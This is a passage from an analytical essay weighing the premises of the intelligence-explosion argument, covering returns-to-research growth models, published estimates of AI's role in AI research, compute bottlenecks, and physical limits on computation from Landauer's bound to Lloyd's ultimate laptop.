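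If Sutherland is roughly right, the model behind the 722 manuscripts already works across more of mathematics, and much faster, than any one person ever has. Whether it also goes deeper than the best mathematicians depends on whether the famous claims are correct, and most of them still await proper review. OpenAI hasn't named the model, so outsiders can't work out how much of its ability comes from imitation and how much from learning from outcomes. But the unit-distance result alone shows that a system that learned partly from human text can correct the people it learned from, in a field far less artificial than Go.

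### Is there a ceiling?

The intelligence measure that Hutter devised with Legg has a maximum score, which AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computation, achieves. Taken at face value, this limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

Hutter illustrates the point with games. A careful adult already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine could play it better. A program could also play chess perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, but no feasible computer can do that. Chess players can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

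A ceiling counts against premise 3 only if people are already near it. Hutter doubts that they are, though he can't rule it out. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people are more intelligent than dogs, and he sees no good reason why the scale should end with us. Go is evidence for his view. Professionals had studied the game for centuries, but programs still surpassed the best of them. One beat Lee, and another then won all 100 of its games against that program. In other fields, the ceiling may be low. The atmosphere is chaotic, so no forecaster, however intelligent, is likely to predict the weather on a particular day six months ahead.

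The apparent gap between us and the ceiling also depends on the scale. If I is a score between 0 and 1, one could use 1/(1 − I) instead. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the same slow approach to a limit looks like explosive growth. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural, but he notes that a tiny lead can still decide who wins, as in a sprint. Premise 3 avoids the problem because it only requires that machines do better than people, on any scale.

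Walsh adds that intelligence might have undiscovered limits. Brain size, for example, seems to limit how many stable relationships a primate can maintain, and in people the limit is between 100 and 250. He sees no reason to think that we are at the limit of intelligence or that the limit is far away. He is right that nobody knows, but results like those in Go so far mostly suggest that there is room above the human level in particular abilities.

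### Fast dogs and tipping points

Some people expect machines to surpass us simply because electronics is faster than nerve cells. Walsh objects, adapting an example from Vinge, that a dog still won't play chess however much its brain is sped up. This is a good objection to treating speed as intelligence, but speed can improve ability if the system has something useful to do with the extra time. With the same learned knowledge, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it could search before moving. By the usual formula for such ratings, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. OpenAI's researchers likewise told Scientific American that they got surprising gains when they let their Olympiad model think for hours instead of minutes.

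A dog can't generate chess moves or recognise a good one, so thinking faster wouldn't help it play. Extra speed does help a machine that has learned to do both, and it helps most where the machine can check its ideas without waiting for results from the real world.

Walsh also objects that the human level is just one point on a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Copernicus and Darwin taught us not to think ourselves special, and he sees no reason why progress should suddenly accelerate when machines pass us. This supports premise 3, because if the human level is not special, nothing about it should stop a machine from going further. Walsh himself predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away. But he doubts that a machine that gets better at its tasks will also get better at learning. In his view, people may still have to do much of the programming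 even if superhuman machines arrive.

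## Do gains in learning compound?

Walsh doubts premise 4, that better learners help to build better learners and that the gains compound. Steady improvement isn't enough to make this true, as the example of computer hardware showed. For an explosion, the yearly percentage gain has to rise, and it has to rise because machines do more of the research, not simply because companies hire more people and buy more chips.

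### The proportionality thesis

Good does not say how large each step is. Chalmers fills this gap with his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true and people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself. If the series continues this way, the 49th machine will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

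The thesis could fail because each gain in learning is much smaller than the last. A 10% gain might make possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on without end gives about 1.21, so the total gain would never exceed about 21%, no matter how many generations followed.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, but he still finds the thesis plausible. His evidence is that small differences between people can have very large effects on what they design. He points out that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

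The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is far too little evidence. He says we can't draw conclusions about the hundredth generation of machines from one comparison in the earliest days of computing, especially since the easy discoveries come early. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. Both objections seem right. It also isn't obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

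Chalmers has another version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It assumes a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. It also assumes that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that large enough increases in G will always increase some capacity H that people care about. If these assumptions are true, G and H will both explode unless something prevents this. G might be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of reasoning.

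This version avoids the charge of confusion because G can simply be the ability to design AI systems. It also doesn't require G to amplify itself forever, only for enough generations to get far beyond people. But it gives no new reason to think that design ability amplifies itself.

### Learning well and designing learners

The argument from learning requires G to be the ability to learn. It is doubtful that this ability qualifies, because learning well and designing learners are different skills. AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in nine hours, but it can't help design its successor. Young children pick up languages more easily than their parents do, without knowing how they do it.

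A defender can answer that AI research is a subject people learn, so if machines can learn whatever people can and then go further, they can learn to do AI research better than people. That would follow from premises 2 and 3, and it is a good reason to expect machines to take over much of the work. But it doesn't follow that each improvement in their learning would make the next one come sooner, because even a team of brilliant researchers can run out of good ideas.

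H is also a problem. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve AI algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so machines might get better and better at software and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the result, while their progress in messier work continues at its old pace. The nine economists consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything.

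An explosion confined to software and mathematics would be too narrow to count as a singularity, but it might spread to other fields. A system that was superhuman only at improving algorithms might discover how to make models learn efficiently while people use them, which would help in almost every field.

### When does research speed up?

Economists who study innovation have a standard model that makes premise 4 more precise:

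dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · R^a

- A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute can do.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work.
- b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
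- c is a constant.

With a fixed number of researchers, A's percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−b). If b is 0.5, that rate halves by the time software is four times as efficient. Human researchers can keep up the pace only if their numbers keep growing.

If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers the chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b). Growth speeds up if a is greater than b, or equivalently if r = a/b is greater than 1.

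The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of cumulative input takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is above 1, the artificial workforce has more than doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Small differences between a and b have large effects after a few doublings:

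| a − b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | About 3½ months |
| 0 | The same | One year |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | About 3½ years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Physics rules that out, as it does for the speed explosion, but growth could still accelerate before reaching physical limits.

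In the bottom row, progress slows but doesn't stop. Efficiency eventually grows as the fifth power of time, so it has no upper limit, unlike the series that ends at 21%. So if r were below 1, machines could still become far more capable than people, but each step would take longer than the last and there would be no explosion.

### Fish, chips and the population of the world

Thorstad mainly objects that believers in a singularity assume extraordinary growth without extraordinary evidence. In an illustration by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that anyone who expects such growth has to show that it would continue through many orders of magnitude, not just that it could begin.

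Thorstad uses world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for part of that time the growth rate was also rising. A well-known model from 1960 extended the curve to an infinite population in 2026. The United Nations now expects the total to level off, and Thorstad gives a projection of about 11 billion in 2100. More people have more children, but this feedback weakened when families became smaller. Nothing in the growth model prevents the exponents a and b from changing in the same way.

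Thorstad also argues that research is like fishing in a pond nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies and governments devoted about 18 times as much effort to them. Thorstad says replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard for machines to make.

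He is right that ideas get harder to find, but the growth model already includes this as b. The issue is whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate, and his example is more favourable than it looks. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while an 18-fold increase in effort is only about four doublings. That makes r roughly 5, well above the threshold of 1.

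This shows that falling research productivity is compatible with explosive growth. If chips had supplied all the research effort in proportion to their transistors, progress would have accelerated even as each idea became harder to find. It doesn't show that chips could have caused an explosion, because doubling the transistors never doubled the number of chip designers. The 18-fold figure counts money for equipment as well as labour, so an increase in labour alone would have achieved less.

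Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves. He notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Hutter's point about scales applies here too. Chess ratings are logarithmic, because every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. The growth model avoids this problem by using the amount of research the machines can do, which someone could in principle measure.

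### Estimates of the returns to research

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published the most prominent attempt to put numbers into the model, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

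They rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software efficiency with the number of people publishing in each subfield. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1.

Averaging the central estimates gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a first doubling of 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the beginning, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

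The value of 1.40 for a is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect them to get in each other's way. Other models of AI research usually assume that a is at most 1. If we set a to 1 and keep the same ratio r, b becomes about 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes nearly two years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but a and b also affect how quickly it does.

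Chan and colleagues' calculation weakens Thorstad's demand for evidence about many orders of magnitude. A tenfold acceleration takes eight or nine doublings of efficiency, or a 360-fold rise. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between its release in 2019 and 2026. So the returns to research would have to stay above 1 over a gain in efficiency no larger than the one researchers have just achieved.

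However, those researchers also had more computing power every year, and some software improvements work well only in large training runs. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of compute than with a little. If some past progress was possible only because compute grew, estimates of r are too high for a world where compute stays fixed.

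Chan and colleagues admit this, and they also name possible errors in the other direction. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Existing estimates of r concern the efficiency of training a model, but the size of an artificial workforce depends more directly on the efficiency of running one.

### Tasks that only people can do

In the model so far, AI does all of AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed the same in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and divides progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute yields on those tasks.

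The standard model doesn't make this distinction, so it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He doubts that any number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips must be spread over more and more tasks, with less compute for each. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both.

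Thorstad describes a similar bottleneck in computer programs. Eliminating nine tenths of a program's running time makes it only ten times faster. Research is more flexible, because extra effort on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. With the flexibility Tadepalli assumes, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do nine tenths.

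His estimates, published in late October 2026, are these:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Efficiency is only just above the threshold. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of cases led to an explosion. The share was zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so better data on this rate could resolve much of the uncertainty.

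The 49% is still generous in one respect, because Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs artificial researchers and leaves out the compute they would need for their experiments.

### Chips for experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea has to test it, usually by training a network. If chips for experiments are scarce, a million artificial researchers might produce ideas far faster than anyone could test them. But that many researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones.

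Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and extra researchers remain useful even if the number of chips is fixed. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips eventually limits progress. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, and there is no sign that they have.

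Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they could measure how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

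But frontier models also grew enormously over those years, and a test that was informative for a small model may be useless for a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated the elasticity again, using as the input the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They got −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

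So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also poor, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and experiments took the other 90%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, but they could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

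Better algorithms don't obviously solve the problem. They let experiments use less compute, but they also make the next frontier model more powerful to the same degree, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Learning to predict large models from small ones would help more. The scaling laws show that this is sometimes possible, and a company that could rely on tests at a thousandth of full size could run a thousand times as many. But the predictions would have to keep improving to sustain an acceleration.

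Cunningham and colleagues discuss a related worry, that better algorithms may be useful only with more training compute. In an extreme case, if compute stayed fixed, capability would eventually stop rising however good the algorithms became. But perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit huge training runs because they expected to have them. With fixed compute, they would have had a reason to look for algorithms that don't need more of it. Past data can't settle this, because compute has never stopped growing.

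### AI's part in AI research

If feedback of this kind is starting, it should be visible at the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work at the company has changed. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents as they would at any technology company. For the next two years, they copied short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited entire files.

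Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a broader measure, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for caution.

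If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the automated work was less important. The remaining tasks may also be harder. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

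The best-known measure of progress on such work is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three, according to Chan and colleagues. If that continued, models could do AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

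The measure has limits. Its tasks come from software and research, and a model that fails half the time needs supervision. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range.

The faster doubling began too early to be the start of an explosion. The trend sped up in 2024, and Anthropic released its first coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. The initial speed-up must have had mostly other causes, such as much higher spending by companies. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- or threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

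The abstract of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Making researchers more productive in general speeds up progress without necessarily changing this number, so fast progress alone doesn't prove that AI improvements are amplifying themselves.

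### Fifteen percent a point

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the present strength of the feedback directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the score. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year. For AI to sustain this pace with no growth in staff or compute, each seven-point gain must make research about three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

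To estimate the real gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the researchers think the engineers very probably exaggerated. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

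So the feedback doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though the margin is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of development, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. In the same formula, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the engineers' 9% would exceed. The threshold goes back up if research input has also grown faster than they assume. This is quite possible, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

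The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the recent figure is probably higher. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says its researchers can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote the note, so it is not an independent check. Chan and colleagues agree the threshold is still ahead but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

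### How long could an acceleration last?

Even if the feedback becomes strong enough, it might produce only a brief spurt of progress. AI is likely to help most with improvements that a computer can check easily, such as making existing programs run faster, and some of these have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two processes each account for half the cost of building a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Reducing the cost of that process further would save almost nothing.

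Training time is another constraint. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes only about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or by shortening training runs. Software that only lets an existing model run with less computation needs no new training run. But if each real advance required training a new model from scratch, efficiency could hardly double every two weeks, however many artificial researchers there were.

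*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that a group of organisations can be self-amplifying even if no single member is, provided that improvements spread between them. A calculation for one company, such as the one for Anthropic, could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry. The effect would be weaker if companies kept their discoveries secret.

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on finite hardware. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. If progress ran at ten times its present pace for one year and then slowed down, AI would make about a decade's progress in that year. This might well be enough for superhuman AI, but a singularity would require the acceleration to last until machines were far more capable than people. Whether it could last that long depends partly on how much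 computation physics allows.

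## Do physical limits rule it out?

Premise 5 is that no physical, economic, historical or political obstacle will stop the process first. The physical obstacles include laws of nature, which no invention can get around, and the limits of present engineering, which better designs may push back. For example, a chip fails if it can't shed enough heat. People who claim that computers are close to their physical limits usually mean the engineering limits.

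Chalmers points out that a shortage of resources is hard to classify. It might be a defeater, which keeps a system from using a capacity it has, or it might mean the system never had the capacity. The classification matters little here, because a machine without the energy to run won't cause a singularity in either case.

### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer has to release some heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Two possible states of the cell have become one. The basic laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one, so the lost difference must survive somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The smallest possible amount is:

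E = k · T · ln 2

- E is the energy released for each bit erased.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree.
- T is the temperature, counted from absolute zero.
- ln 2 is about 0.69.

Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, roughly 300 degrees above absolute zero. In 2012, physicists measured the heat from erasing a single bit. A few critics think Landauer's derivation is circular, but most physicists accept the bound.

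A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Erasing a bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The same limit applies to any computer that runs on 20 watts at room temperature.

Computing doesn't have to involve erasing, though. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs could produce a 0, so a gate that outputs 0 has lost information. A gate that passes its inputs along with the answer loses nothing, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that such reversible steps are enough for any computation. In principle, these steps don't have to release any minimum amount of heat, but real computers make errors and have to erase them, and erasing a bit quickly takes more energy than Landauer's minimum.

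### How much does a brain compute?

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and considered four ways to estimate how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does. The first is to count the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. For example, a brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells. If each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations to model, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The second is to take a part whose work computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up the operations it needs to the whole brain. The third applies Landauer's bound to the brain's energy use, and the fourth starts from the signal traffic inside the brain.

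Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. Hutter cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, a much narrower range than the evidence supports. Carlsmith stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Even a range this wide is useful when we compare it with real machines. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts.

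| Operations a second to match one brain | Power the chips would need | Brains' worth of operations from 946 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 watt | 946 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 watts | 9.5 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 kilowatts | 95,000 |
| 10²¹ | 100 megawatts | 9 |

The figures in the last column are too optimistic, because a data centre also uses electricity for cooling and networking, and its chips rarely run at full speed. But even in the bottom row, a single existing data centre comes close to a brain's raw computing speed.

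Carlsmith warns that to be capable, a fast computer would also need enough memory, fast access to it and the right software, which might be very hard to create. Training a network takes far more computation than using it. One image-recognition network he mentions takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹.

A person's learning also uses a lot of computation. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years of life comes to about 10²⁴ operations, the figure Forethought uses. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 had taken about twenty times that many by 2023, yet GPT-4 was not superhuman at most intellectual work. If the brain estimate is anywhere near right, GPT-4 fell short because of how it learned, not because it used too few operations.

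Forethought takes such comparisons as a sign that software can still improve a great deal. It assumed that GPT-6 would train with 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime's worth, then multiplied that gap by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because people don't learn as efficiently as they could. The middle of the resulting range is a trillionfold improvement. That figure is little more than a guess, since it depends on the uncertain estimate of the brain's computation and on a forecast of GPT-6's size. We can be more confident in the weaker conclusion that people learn with far less computation than today's models use.

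### A one-kilogram computer

Landauer's bound limits how much information a computer can erase with a given amount of power. Quantum mechanics also limits how fast any computer can run. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated this limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000).

To carry out an operation, part of the computer has to change from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. The more energy it has, the faster it can do this, and the maximum rate is:

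N = 2E / πħ

N is the number of operations per second, E is the energy available and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula E = mc², so N is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't increase N, because each gets less energy and runs more slowly.

Nobody is likely to build this machine. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into something like a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd also calculated that, even with only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting its errors would require it to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

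Lloyd gives a lower figure for ordinary matter. If each of the 10²⁵ or so atomic nuclei in a kilogram stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Heat would keep a conventional computer far below this rate. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Only reversible computing could come near such a rate.

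The speed of light sets a third limit, on how fast a computer's parts can communicate. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. In Lloyd's explosive laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so its parts would have to work mostly separately, as they would in any large, fast computer. But brains have the same problem in a worse form, because nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at best. They need at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could send messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

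All these limits are finite, so physics forbids endless growth. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that even the whole universe can have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. But none of the calculations puts the limit at the human level. Going from 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middling estimate for a brain, to the 10⁴⁰ possible for a kilogram of ordinary matter would take 83 doublings. Machines could stop improving after a small fraction of those doublings and still far surpass people, provided that the extra computation made them more intelligent.

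Hutter allows that practical difficulties could stop the process long before it reaches these physical limits. The result might then resemble earlier economic revolutions more than a singularity. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled about every 900 years in the age of farming and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became much faster, but it then settled at a new steady rate.

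### Chips that wait for their memory

Most of the time and energy in a modern AI chip goes into moving numbers. Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights, each stored in one byte. To produce the next token, the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes from memory. At 5,000 gigabytes a second, this takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 200 billion operations, which a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second can finish in 0.2 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time.

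The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that one reading of the weights can contribute to a hundred answers. Another is to put more memory close to the processor, but a bigger memory takes up more room, so its far side takes longer to reach. Engineers can also stack memory and processors in layers, but this makes heat harder to remove from the inner layers and faults more common. In an online comment, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, then a doctoral student, argued that nobody will ever build a silicon computer as dense as the brain, because it would overheat.

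That may be true, but a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Spreading it over a building solves the density problem but creates a communication problem, which is worst in training. The chips that train a large model each work on part of the data, then combine their results before the next step. Adding chips lets each step process more data, but a step can't take less time than the chips need to exchange results. Past a certain point, the model also learns little more from a larger step than from a smaller one.

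### Dettmers against the forecasts

Dettmers used these engineering problems to make a case against superhuman AI in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He has specialised in running AI models with less memory. He starts from the claim that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Language models fit this pattern, as the scaling laws showed. For years, graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on, improved fast enough to cover the rising cost. Dettmers thinks this has ended. In his view, GPU performance for the money peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-off changes, such as special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits.

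The shift to smaller number formats illustrates his point. Designers have halved the size of each number twice, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. They can halve it only twice more before they reach a single bit, and accuracy suffers long before that.

He expected improvements in how chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027, and wrote that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He also thinks the transformer is close to the best design that physics allows. On this view, a superintelligence would find little left to improve in hardware or network design. It would fill gaps in what machines can do without setting off a runaway process.

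Other estimates of how much hardware can still improve are much higher. Forethought reports an Epoch AI estimate that today's type of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Near Landauer's bound, the improvement would be about three million-fold if one operation erases about ten bits. The 200-fold figure concerns energy and Dettmers's claim concerns price, so both could be true, but it would be hard to say that a 200-fold energy saving is not a meaningful improvement. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on the low-level programs that run on chips. He thinks that present chips are badly underused and that designing software and hardware together will yield the next tenfold gain. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the example of the waiting chip suggests that chips do have unused capacity.

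Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support a larger brain as well as her own, and that computers are approaching similar limits. The comparison hurts his case more than it helps. If food limits human brains, the limit is biological, and Colossus 2 has about 47 million times as much power as a brain.

Epoch AI was more hopeful in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch examined whether electricity, chip manufacturing, data or communication delays would end this growth. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest constraints, and communication delays would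 matter only for larger runs.

Electricity supply has kept up with this forecast so far. Epoch expected single sites to supply between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Colossus 2 was already close to the bottom of that range in 2026. The growth of training runs is harder to check, because the leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use.

The results of 2026 count against Dettmers's suggestion that AI was reaching a plateau. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics. But his deadline for scaling, two years after his essay, isn't until December 2027. It is also unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. If most of it came from better methods, he could be right about hardware but wrong that progress will stop.

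Fourfold growth a year can't go on for very long. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Colossus 2 alone would use about 8 terawatt-hours a year at full power. Forethought puts AI's share of the world's electricity at between 0.1% and 0.3%. A share of 0.2% that doubled every year would pass 25% within seven years. Long before then, AI companies would be waiting for power stations, transmission lines and chip factories, all of which take years to build.

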